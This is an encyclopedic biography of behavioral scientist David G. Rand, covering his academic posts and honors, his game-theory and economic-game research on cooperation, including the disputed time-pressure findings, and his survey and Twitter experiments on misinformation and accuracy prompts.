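# David G. Rand: a career from cooperation research to misinformation and AI persuasion

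## Education, university posts and honors

David G. Rand is an American behavioral scientist at Cornell University. He became known for research on why people help others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the late 2010s he began studying why people believe and share false news, and more recently he has studied written conversations in which AI models change people's minds. Both his degrees are in biology, and he has since held posts in psychology, economics, management, marketing and information science.

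Rand's full title at Cornell is Henrietta Johnson Louis Professor and Professor of Information Science, Marketing, and Psychology, according to *Beyond The Lab* (2026), from Pitt's School of Computing and Information, which hosted him as a speaker. Laura Reiley, who hosts Cornell's podcast, listed the college for each subject in Research Matters' *David Rand on how AI shapes our choices*: information science is in the Cornell Bowers College of Computing and Information Science, marketing in the SC Johnson College of Business, and psychology in the College of Arts and Sciences. Rand also directs the Human Cooperation Laboratory, which takes PhD students through the Cornell programs in all three subjects.

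### From Cornell to Harvard

Rand grew up in Ithaca, New York, where his father taught applied mathematics at Cornell. He enrolled there in 2000 as a computer science major but left the subject after three semesters. In *The Cost of Cooperating* (2016), an interview with the website Edge, Rand recalled that computer science at Cornell turned out to be about doing math, whereas he liked writing programs. He moved to biology and wrote two senior theses, one a mathematical model of photosynthesis and the other a computer analysis of musical melodies. His only psychology course was on the psychology of music, which he took because he played in rock bands. He graduated summa cum laude in computational biology in 2004.

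For the next two years he worked as a mathematical modeler at Gene Network Sciences, a biotech startup in Ithaca, where he modeled the electrical properties of heart cells. In 2006 he entered Harvard's PhD program in systems biology, which studies how the parts of a living system work together. He later told MIT News that he arrived without a firm idea of what he wanted to study. He decided after taking a class on evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of which strategies natural selection favors. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist who had worked on cooperation since the early 1990s, became his adviser. Rand finished in 2009 with a dissertation that Harvard's *David Rand* page lists as "A Systems Approach to the Evolution of Cooperation".

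Rand recalled that nearly everyone else in his program did biomedical research, much of it on cancer, and that an illness in his family that year made such work feel pressing. He had the training for it, but he told Edge that he "fell so in love with the prisoner's dilemma and cooperation" that he could not stop thinking about them. He also said he knew he had chosen the work he enjoyed over the work that seemed most useful, and he attributed his later interest in practical projects to that.

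In *Playing a new tune*, an MIT News profile from his years at MIT, Rand also described an earlier influence. He had grown up assuming that people are selfish by nature, but when he toured with punk bands as a student, strangers kept putting them up for the night and making them breakfast, and a mechanic once fixed their van for free.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Rand uses "cooperation" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. He told the Yale Daily News that he is interested in "why people pay costs to benefit others". The prisoner's dilemma reduces that question to a game in which two people each make one choice. Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the game during the Cold War to think about arms races.

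Suppose each player can pay 1 to give the other player 2. Paying is cooperating and keeping the money is defecting. Both choose at the same time, with these results:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You gain 1, the other gains 1 | You lose 1, the other gains 2 |
| **You defect** | You gain 2, the other loses 1 | Both get 0 |

Defecting always earns you 1 more than cooperating. You get 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get nothing, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

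Cooperating can earn you more than defecting when you play the same person repeatedly. Let *w* be the chance that the two of you play another round, and suppose your partner plays tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies your last move. If you always cooperate, you earn 1 in every round, for an average total of 1/(1 − *w*). If you always defect, you earn 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns more when *w* is above one half. More generally, the chance of meeting again has to exceed what you give up by cooperating divided by what your partner gains from it. Reputation can also make cooperation worthwhile between people who will never meet again, provided that others are watching and will treat them accordingly.

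This kind of cooperation is good strategy, and Rand is careful not to call it altruism. Many people also cooperate in a single anonymous round, where their choice can't affect how others treat them later. That is harder to explain, and Rand spent most of his early career on it.

### Postdoctoral years and the two kinds of thinking

Rand stayed at Harvard until 2013, holding several overlapping posts. In the CV he put out while at MIT, Rand (2020) lists a research scientist job at Nowak's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics from 2009 to 2013 and a fellowship from 2009 to 2011 at Berkman, a Harvard institute for the study of the internet now called the Berkman Klein Center. He also lists two posts in the psychology department, a prize fellowship from 2010 to 2012 and then an ordinary postdoctoral fellowship until 2013. Brief biographies mention only one of these roles. In *About David*, a page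 from his MIT years, Rand describes the whole period from 2009 to 2013 as a postdoctoral post in psychology, although his CV dates his first psychology appointment to 2010. The Berkman Klein Center called him a research scientist at Nowak's program when it announced a talk of his in November 2010.

The 2010 talk was about running experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where researchers can recruit participants online.

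Rand's adviser in the psychology department was Joshua Greene, who studies moral dilemmas. Rand credits Greene with introducing him to the contrast between intuition and deliberation, a theme in nearly all his work since. Intuition means fast, easy processes that supply a default response and are largely insensitive to the details of a situation. Deliberation takes time and effort but can adjust to those details. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made the distinction famous in the study of individual judgment, but the standard game theory models of cooperation gave each agent a strategy without modeling any psychology behind it.

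Rand asked which of the two kinds of thinking makes people cooperate. He argued that people cooperate by default, contrary to the common view that they are selfish by default and need self-control to do right by others. He reasoned that a sensible default is whatever usually works. In a well-functioning society, most dealings involve people who will meet again or whose reputations are at stake, so cooperating usually works and becomes a habit. In the terms of the game above, someone whose dealings nearly always have *w* above one half does well to cooperate without thinking. In a single anonymous round, where *w* is zero, the same habit lowers that person's payoff by 1, but they will notice only if they stop to think.

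This implies that deliberation should make people less generous when selfishness clearly benefits them, but not when cooperation is in their interest anyway. Rand's early experiments supported this prediction, though other researchers have since contested the result.

Rand differs from evolutionary psychologists such as John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who, as he describes them, see such tendencies as modules built into the brain. He thinks people mostly learn them. He reasons that the benefit of cooperating depends on what everyone else is doing, so a creature born to cooperate would do badly among defectors, while one that could learn whether others cooperate would do well with cooperators and defectors alike.

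Rand's research on misinformation also compared intuition with deliberation. Although stopping to think may make people more selfish in one-shot games, he reported with Bence Bago and Gordon Pennycook that it makes people less likely to believe false headlines. Pennycook, a psychologist, became his main partner in that research.

### Yale and MIT

Rand joined Yale in 2013 as an assistant professor of psychology, with courtesy appointments in economics and in the School of Management. He told the Yale Daily News that the faculty in those three fields had drawn him, and that people there seemed "genuinely excited" that his work crossed disciplines. Also in 2013, he became director of the Applied Cooperation Team, which he had started with the economists Erez Yoeli and Syon Bhanot and his graduate student Gordon Kraft-Todd. The team advised companies and government bodies on matters such as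 charitable giving and energy conservation, and asked for publishable data instead of a fee.

Sources give different dates for his promotions at Yale. MIT News dates his tenure to 2018, and some accounts put his promotion to associate professor in 2017. His CV lists him as associate professor without tenure in 2016 and with tenure in 2017. The CV is the most detailed record, and it fits the Edge interview of November 2016, in which he already called himself an associate professor.

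Rand's shift from cooperation to misinformation also began at Yale. Pennycook joined his laboratory as a postdoctoral fellow in 2016. Through the end of that year, nearly all the invited talks on Rand's CV are about cooperation. The next one, in October 2017, is titled "Understanding and combating fake news", and every later one is at least partly about that subject.

In 2018 Rand moved to the MIT Sloan School of Management as a tenured associate professor, with a second appointment in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and an affiliation with the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society. He received the Erwin H. Schell Professorship in 2019 and later became a full professor. He belonged to Sloan's marketing group and taught consumer behavior to MBA students. He told MIT News that his work was "very MIT, very Sloan" in its attention to networks and practical effects, and that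 on a visit he had seen many connections with work in marketing and elsewhere at MIT.

By his own account, a business school was still an odd place for him to end up. "I started as a punk rocker, then became a computational biologist," he told Allen (2021), in *2021 Best 40-Under-40 Professors*, before adding behavioral economist and cognitive psychologist to the list. He has presented the detours as an advantage. In the Edge interview, he said he came to social science late enough that he hadn't absorbed the habits of any single discipline, and he could pick what made sense from psychology and from economics. He described himself to MIT News as "multilingual in a scientific sense." Collaborations across fields often fail because each field has its own dialect, he said, and he had spent enough time in several to speak them.

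### Return to Cornell

Rand returned to Cornell, his first university, in 2025. Cornell Bowers (2025) welcomed him that September as one of five new faculty members. He already worked with Pennycook, who was a Cornell professor by then. In *Postdoc opp @ MIT/Cornell*, Rand had advertised for a researcher to join both his MIT laboratory and Pennycook's at Cornell, starting as early as fall 2024. Thomas Costello, a psychologist and former member of Rand's laboratory, was the third partner in that search.

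He has kept two positions at MIT. MIT Sloan's *David G. Rand* page lists him as a visiting professor. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *David Rand* page lists him as a research affiliate who leads its research group on misinformation and fake news.

### Honors

Rand's CV covers the honors up to 2020, and the Berkman Klein Center and MIT Sloan list later ones.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | What it was for |
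|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Smart List | *Wired* magazine | Being one of "50 people who will change the world" |
| 2012 | Science Fellow | PopTech, a conference in Camden, Maine | A fellowship for scientists; his talk there was on designing a cooperative world |
| 2015 | Arthur Greer Memorial Prize | Yale University | Outstanding scholarly publication or research |
| 2017 | Researcher of the Year, with Pennycook | International Fact-Checking Network, Poynter Institute | Research relevant to fact-checking |
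| 2020 | Early Career Impact Award | Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences (FABBS) | Major early-career contributions to the sciences of mind, brain and behavior |
| 2021 | Best 40-Under-40 Professors | Poets&Quants, a business school news site | Research and teaching at a business school |
| 2026 | Newcomb Cleveland Prize, with Costello and Pennycook | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | A 2024 paper in *Science* on AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories |
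| 2026 | Publication award | Behavioral Science & Policy Association | A paper on COVID by MIT Sloan faculty and researchers |

The Society for Judgment and Decision Making nominated Rand for the FABBS award, which recognized his work on both cooperation and misinformation. In *Driving Decisions Towards Truthfulness and Conscience* (2020), FABBS described his experiments on inattention and the sharing of false headlines, as well as a study of volunteers in Connecticut who were better at persuading neighbors to install solar panels if they had installed panels themselves. When Poets&Quants chose him the following year, he had more than 24,000 citations on Google Scholar, the most of any professor in the nearly ten years of its list. By then he had also won the first AMA-EBSCO award for responsible research in marketing, which the American Marketing Association gives for credible work that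 is useful to society.

The Newcomb Cleveland Prize is the most prominent of these. The AAAS has given it since 1923 for the most outstanding paper of the year and treats it as its top honor, Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Costello was the lead author of the winning paper. Rand's (2026) note to the laboratory, *2026 AAAS Newcomb Cleveland Prize*, congratulated "Tom" on the win and explained that the prize is essentially a best-paper award for *Science*. The paper has since received an expression of concern, which is a journal's notice that possible problems are still under evaluation, not a retraction.

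Several papers Rand co-wrote have also won prizes. "The Online Laboratory", written with John Horton and Richard Zeckhauser about experiments in online labor markets, won the editor's prize from *Experimental Economics*. The International Social Cognition Network chose a paper simulating how groups form among identical individuals as its best paper of 2014. Rand was the last of eight authors on a paper about a statistical method for sorting written survey answers by topic, which won the Gosnell Prize for political methodology.

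## Models and economic games: the work on cooperation

To study cooperation, Rand built game theory models to work out when helping others should benefit the helper, and he paid people to play similar games to see what they did. In Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned*, he described himself as having "a foot in each world."

A model can show which strategy earns the most under stated assumptions, such as how often players meet again, but not whether those assumptions hold for real people. A paid game shows what people do with real money, and an experimenter who changes one rule at a time can tell which change affected their behavior. But the stakes are usually a few dollars, and the players are usually students or online workers, who may not act in an abstract game as they would with a neighbor. Samuel Arbesman, who ran one of these experiments with Rand, told The Harvard Crimson in 2011 that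 they were assuming their simple model "incorporates a certain amount of truth for the world at large."

### The public goods game

Most of Rand's experiments used the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose four players get $1 each and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing.

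| Players who give | Pot after doubling | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $8 | $2.00 | (no keepers) |
| Three | $6 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| One | $2 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| None | $0 | (no givers) | $1.00 |

You get back only 50 cents of each dollar you give, so you always earn more by keeping your money. But if all four players keep their money, each ends with $1 instead of $2.

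### Punishment and reward

When people play this game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Earlier experiments had suggested that contributions hold up if players can pay to punish those who give little. Rand wrote two papers with Nowak, Anna Dreber of the Stockholm School of Economics and Drew Fudenberg, an economist at Harvard, on whether punishment was worth its cost.

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues recruited 104 people from Boston-area colleges to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another, high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. Some participants had a third option of paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

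The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of choices in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average earnings did not rise, because punishment cost both sides money. The people who punished most earned the least, and in the first version the top five earners never punished. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, much as in tit-for-tat. Punishment often provoked more punishment, and two players finished one six-round game 20 and 14 units down.

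*When Punishment Pays* (2013) pointed out a limitation of *Winners don't punish*, which studied games between pairs. In a pair, you can already hurt a defector by defecting, so punishment adds little. In a larger group, defecting also hurts those who cooperated, so punishment is useful because you can aim it at one person.

In the second paper, *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) put 192 people into groups of four for 50 rounds of a public goods game. Each player got 20 units per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions to the pot by 1.6. Some groups played only this game. In the others, players could also respond to each group member after every round. Depending on the group, they could punish, reward, or do either. Players kept the same identities throughout, so they knew who had done what to them. Many earlier experiments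 had shuffled identities between rounds, which made it impossible to return a favor or take revenge.

Contributions fell in the groups that played only the basic game and stayed high in all the others. Reward sustained contributions as well as punishment did, and groups that could reward earned more in total. Their higher earnings were partly due to the design, because rewards created new money while punishments destroyed it. Groups with punishment earned about the same share of their maximum possible earnings as groups with reward. Groups that could only punish earned more than groups that could do neither, which supports the critics' point that punishment can be profitable in groups.

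The better evidence for reward comes from the 11 groups that had both options. Groups more likely to reward good contributors contributed more and earned more, while groups more likely to punish low contributors did not contribute more and earned slightly less. This is a correlation across few groups, and it may not hold everywhere. In a similar experiment with students in Romania, linking the public goods game to one-on-one games did not raise contributions, because the students did not penalize bad behavior.

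### Networks and reputation

Outside the laboratory, people can also respond to a selfish partner by leaving. Rand studied this with Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist who studies social networks. They recruited nearly 800 people online and put them in groups of 20 to 30 (Harvard Gazette, 2011). Each person was linked to some of the others and could pay to benefit either all of these neighbors or none of them.

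Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four arrangements of the links between players. Cooperation declined when the experimenters reshuffled the links at random every round, when the links never changed, and when players could change them only occasionally. It stayed high only when players could change their links often. These players dropped defectors and connected to cooperators. Evolutionary models had predicted this result.

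Rand's later work showed that fixed links can support cooperation too, if people have few enough neighbors. Models predict that cooperation survives on a fixed network when the ratio of its benefit to its cost is larger than the number of neighbors each person has. For example, if paying 1 creates 6 in benefits, cooperation should last when everyone has four neighbors but not when everyone has eight. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues found that people's behavior fit this rule.

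Rand tested the effect of reputation in a field experiment with Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman and Nowak. An electric utility in California wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand was high. Joining was mildly inconvenient but helped prevent blackouts for everyone, so the choice resembled a public goods game. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked residents for their name and unit number, while others asked only for an anonymous code.

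*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, published in PNAS in 2013, reported that among 1,408 residents, 3.0 percent signed up with a code and 8.8 percent with their name. The utility had previously offered $25 to join, which raised sign-ups by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The researchers calculated that the utility would need to pay $174 to match the effect of names, assuming the effect of money grows in proportion to the amount.

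If reputation explains this, names should matter most to people who will keep seeing their neighbors. Names raised sign-ups from 2.4 to 9.9 percent among owners, but only from 4.5 to 5.9 percent among renters, an increase that could be due to chance. They also had a clear effect in apartment buildings but not in houses.

A further test is less convincing. Another 1,005 residents got mailers that did not describe the program as a public good. Of these residents, 6.1 percent signed up when they could do so anonymously and 8.6 percent when they had to give their names, a smaller difference than with the other mailer. Yoeli and colleagues took this as support for the reputation account. But about the same share signed up by name with either mailer. The difference was smaller because more people signed up anonymously without the public-good appeal, and a concern for reputation does not obviously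 explain that.

### Spontaneous giving and calculated greed

In "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed" (*Nature*, 2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the idea that people give in a single anonymous game because cooperating is a habit from daily life. This idea became known as the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb).

Rand and his colleagues first found that people who decided faster also gave more. This correlation did not show that speed causes generosity, so they also ran experiments in which they tried to change how people decided. In two of them, one online and one with college students in a laboratory, participants played a four-person public goods game once. Some had to choose within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In other experiments, participants first recalled a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had worked out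 well for them. With both methods, people gave more when encouraged to rely on intuition than when encouraged to deliberate. Among the laboratory students who kept to their time limits, those under time pressure gave about 15 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

The hypothesis also predicts that the effect should be absent in experienced players of such games, who may have learned that giving loses money, and in people who distrust others, who may never have formed the habit. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, found that time pressure raised giving only among people who were both new to such games and trusting. When they changed the payoffs so that giving also earned the giver the most, time pressure made no difference. Experience was a practical problem for the online studies because, as Rand told Yale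 Daily News, many people on Mechanical Turk are "fantastically experienced" in economic games.

Results from Rand's own laboratory were not always consistent. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased giving when they described the game as a competition, but not when they described it in the usual cooperative way. They argued that people who give in a competition can't simply be following a social norm. But the hypothesis had not predicted that the effect would disappear under the usual description.

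### A model of when to stop and think

In 2016 Rand and Adam Bear, a doctoral student at Yale, published a model of how such habits could evolve. Earlier models usually gave agents one game to play. Bear and Rand's agents face two kinds of encounter and can't tell them apart without effort. Some encounters have future consequences, which can make cooperating the better choice, while the rest are one-shot, so defecting is always better.

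Each agent has a default, either to cooperate or to defect, which it applies to both kinds of encounter. It can also give up some payoff to deliberate, find out which kind it is facing and choose accordingly. The amount it gives up varies from one encounter to the next, much as thinking is harder when you are tired or rushed. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

Suppose cooperating costs 1 and a share *p* of encounters have future consequences. An agent that cooperates by default gains from deliberating only in one-shot encounters, where it saves the 1 it would have given away. Those make up 1 − *p* of all encounters, so deliberating is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 1 − *p*. That threshold is 0.2 if 80 percent of encounters have future consequences and 0.05 if 95 percent do.

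An agent that defects by default can gain from deliberating only when an encounter has future consequences and the partner also cooperates. In a population of such agents, the partner usually won't, so the agent has little reason to deliberate. The model therefore has two main outcomes, and deliberation doesn't make agents more generous in either. Agents defect without deliberating when future consequences are rare. When future consequences are common, they cooperate by default and sometimes deliberate in order to defect.

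That last result depends on an assumption about how the effort needed to deliberate varies. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) showed that under other assumptions, agents can evolve that defect by default and cooperate after thinking. This can happen if thinking is easy often enough, because an agent is then more likely to meet a partner who has also thought and decided to cooperate.

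Bear and Rand's model also leaves out people who keep cooperating after thinking about it. In his Edge interview, Rand said that some of these people hold moral views against selfishness, and others expect to feel guilty if they keep the money.

### The replication dispute

Critics of the 2012 experiments focused on the people who missed the time limit. About half of those under time pressure answered too late, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out of the main analysis. Tinghög and colleagues objected in 2013 that excluding them could create a difference where none existed.

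Suppose time pressure has no effect. Half of the people are fast and give 60 percent of their money, while the other half are slow and give 40 percent. Both conditions then average 50 percent. Dropping the slow people from the time-pressure condition raises its average to 60 percent, but the delay condition stays at 50 because nearly everyone can wait. This creates a 10-point difference that time pressure did not cause. The concern was realistic because Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that faster people give more.

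Neither of the two time-pressure experiments showed a significant difference when all participants were included. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied in 2013 that the difference was significant when they combined the two experiments. Other researchers, including Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), then had trouble reproducing the effect.

Rand responded to the mixed results with a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate an overall effect. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) covered 67 studies and 17,647 people. In 51 of the studies, with more than 15,000 people, participants always earned the most by keeping their money, and they gave 17 percent more when the experimenters promoted intuition. In the other studies, where giving could also serve the giver's own interest, deliberation did not reduce giving. Rand's hypothesis had predicted this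 contrast, and he considered it more important than the 17 percent increase.

The 17 percent figure combines several ways of promoting intuition, and the result for time pressure alone was much weaker. In the time-pressure studies, the difference was 4.3 percentage points when Rand counted only people who kept to the limits and 1.3 points when he counted everyone. Results also varied by research group. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), groups unaffiliated with Rand's ran 12 of the 27 studies that used time limits, and none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation.

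In the largest direct test, *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 participants at 21 laboratories in 12 countries. Each laboratory committed to its plan in advance. Rand provided the original materials, reviewed the protocol and suggested adding a visible timer.

| Difference in giving, time pressure minus delay | Original experiment | Replication |
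|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |

Time pressure made no difference when the analysis included everyone. Leaving out people who had missed the time limits produced a gap of about 10 points, as the critics' argument would predict. Rand had suggested that experience of similar games and trust in others would both matter, but leaving out experienced people did not reveal an effect, and neither did accounting for how much people trusted others.

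Rand's side has one good argument, which is that two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the 10-second limit, and a test can understate an effect when most participants don't follow the instructions. But missed deadlines can't explain the whole result. If time pressure had added 10 points for the third who kept to the limit and nothing for the others, the average would have risen by about 3.5 points. The replication's 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 1.9 points, so an average increase that large is unlikely. An effect of 1.3 points, as in Rand's meta-analysis, is still possible.

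Later experiments tried to get more people to answer in time, with conflicting results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* found that time pressure increased cooperation, and described this as the first independent evidence for the effect. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) found no significant effect. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) used a stricter limit of 5 seconds and found that contributions were slightly lower under pressure, averaging 6.20 against 6.50.

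Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, had already argued that 10 seconds leaves people some time to reason. When they put participants under extreme time pressure, or tired them out mentally first, participants became more selfish. This is a bigger problem for Rand than a failed replication, because under his hypothesis people should be most cooperative when they have the least chance to think.

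Kvarven and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2020, with 82 experiments and more than 29,000 people. They found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation overall, but no clear effect when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Such instructions may make people more intuitive, but they may also lead participants to think they ought to be kind. Rand had extended his own analysis to 91 experiments in a 2019 working paper and again concluded that intuition favors cooperation.

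The evidence is now against the claim that made the 2012 paper famous, that people give noticeably more when they have to decide quickly. Time pressure may still have a small effect, and appeals to emotion may have a larger one. Rand's broader idea, that people carry habits of cooperation from daily life into one-shot games, is harder to test because a time limit is only an indirect test of habit. Researchers still use the method. *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* (2023) applied the same 10-second limit to people of different ages, on the premise that intuition seems to support cooperation in adults.

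## Survey experiments and platform data: the work on misinformation

Rand began studying misinformation soon after the US presidential election of November 2016. By the first week of January 2017, he and Gordon Pennycook were surveying people about false headlines from the campaign.

Pennycook described the change in a 2024 podcast interview, Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a 'prebunking' technique*. He grew up in a small town in Saskatchewan and stopped believing in God, though as far as he could tell, nobody around him had. That made him curious about why people believe different things. He wrote his PhD at the University of Waterloo on how people reason and why they rely on intuition, then moved to Yale in 2016. When the public began to worry about false news after the election, he applied the questions he was already studying to false news.

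Pennycook's and Rand's interests already overlapped. In 2012, they had co-written separate papers, each with other researchers, linking analytic thinking to religious disbelief. Pennycook brought tests of how people reason and research on strange beliefs, while Rand brought his work on intuition and deliberation and long experience running experiments online. They kept working together after both left Yale in 2018, Pennycook for the University of Regina and Rand for MIT.

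### Who believes false headlines

They first asked whether reasoning makes people less likely to believe false political news. The legal scholar Dan Kahan had argued that people use reasoning to defend what their side believes. If so, better reasoners should be more likely to believe false stories that favor their own party. The older view was that reasoning helps people notice when a story is implausible.

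In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand tested these views in two surveys with 3,446 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines laid out as Facebook posts. They also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

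People with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, including when the headlines favored their own party. They were no more likely to believe false stories that suited their side, contrary to Kahan's prediction.

The title makes the result sound stronger than it was. The correlation between test scores and the ability to tell true from false was 0.27 in the first survey and 0.22 in the second, so the scores accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the differences between people in that ability. A correlation also can't show that thinking harder would have helped. Their later experiment with Bence Bago was better evidence for that, because the same people judged headlines quickly and then again with time to think.

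Pennycook told PsyPost (2018) about another limit of the study, which they had not run on a real platform "since I don't own Facebook." People who scored well on the test were less willing to share false headlines but, puzzlingly, also less willing to share true ones. Being good at spotting false news did not reliably lead people to share better news.

### Why people share what they don't believe

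Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) examined that puzzle in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

| Difference in "yes" answers | Is it accurate? | Would you share it? |
|---|---|---|
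| True headlines compared with false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Headlines favoring your party compared with the other party | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 percent of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1 percent said they would consider sharing it.

Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy when they share, even though they care about it. Most of their participants said it was very important to share only accurate news. Rand told FABBS that on social media people are instead thinking, "if I share this, how many 'likes' will I get?" People might also share false news because they mistake it for true news, or because they care more about supporting their side than about accuracy.

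If that is right, reminding people about accuracy should improve what they share, even without telling them which stories are false. The researchers tested this by first asking some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. In two experiments, this prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale and left willingness to share true ones unchanged. In a third experiment, asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect, so just answering a question about a headline was not enough.

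Another experiment estimated how much each explanation contributes. Some people rated the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it, and they shared about 51 percent fewer false headlines than people who did not. The researchers attributed this difference to inattention. The remaining 49 percent consisted of headlines that people had rated as accurate (33 percent), which the researchers attributed to confusion, and headlines they had rated as inaccurate (16 percent), which the researchers attributed to a deliberate choice to share something false.

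The figure for inattention may be too high, because someone who has just called a headline inaccurate may be embarrassed to admit they would share it anyway. The main analysis also included only 398 people, and the researchers chose how to divide up the results after running the experiment.

### The Twitter experiment

A survey only measures what people say they would share, so the researchers also ran a field experiment on Twitter. They looked for users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated highly untrustworthy. Twitter accounts could send private messages only to their followers, so the researchers followed these users from accounts with names such as "CookingBot" and waited for some to follow back.

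They then sent 5,379 users a message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a non-political headline was. The users did not know they were in a study. The researchers randomly chose the day each user got the message, so they could compare users who had just received it with users who had not yet received it.

They scored the news sites that users linked to over the next 24 hours, using fact-checkers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and *The New York Times* 0.93. The average score before the message was 0.34, and the message raised it by 0.007, or about 2 percent. The increase was nearly 5 percent if you leave out days when users would have posted nothing anyway.

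This is a very small change, less than a thirtieth of the gap between Breitbart and Fox News. But the researchers couldn't tell who had read the message, so they counted everyone they sent it to, which probably made the effect look smaller. The improvement was limited to posts that users shared without adding anything. That fits the inattention account, since people presumably think less about those posts.

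Rand and Mohsen Mosleh, who also worked on this experiment, found in another Twitter study that correcting people can backfire. After people were corrected by another user for posting false political news, the content they shared became more partisan, more toxic and lower in quality.

### Do accuracy prompts replicate?

In 2020, a paper by Pennycook, Rand and others reported that an accuracy prompt "nearly tripled" the difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021).

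The replication found no effect among its first 701 participants. It then recruited more people, as planned for that case, and found a small effect among all 1,583. The difference between true and false headlines was 1.4 times as large with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original. Roozenbeek and colleagues considered this a partial success.

They also noticed that the original researchers had planned to test whether the prompt reduced sharing of false headlines. The original experiment instead found more sharing of true ones, and the published paper did not mention the earlier prediction. The replication found less sharing of false headlines, as originally predicted. Some of the same critics later argued in a letter that prompts have little or no effect on American conservatives.

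In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 experiments on these prompts that their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Including the 11 experiments they had not previously published guarded against reporting only the successes.

| Average willingness to share (0 to 1) | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
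|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| With a prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

The difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines grew by about 70 percent, which sounds large because the difference was small to begin with. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10 percent, which gives a better idea of how much less false news people would share. Pennycook and Rand called the effects modest.

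The analysis countered some of the criticism. In the more representative samples, prompts worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. On Mechanical Turk, they worked less well for Republicans but still had some effect. But one research group ran every experiment. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, also from 2022, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged that they didn't know whether prompts would affect "super-spreaders", the few users who share a great deal of misinformation.

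Antonio Arechar, an economist in Mexico who had worked on the Twitter experiment, led the largest test outside the United States. For *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023), Arechar, Allen and colleagues surveyed 34,286 people about COVID-19 headlines. Accuracy prompts improved the quality of what people were willing to share on average, but the effect varied between countries and was largest where people were much better at judging accuracy than at choosing what to share. A prompt can do little where that gap is small or where people believe the false claim.

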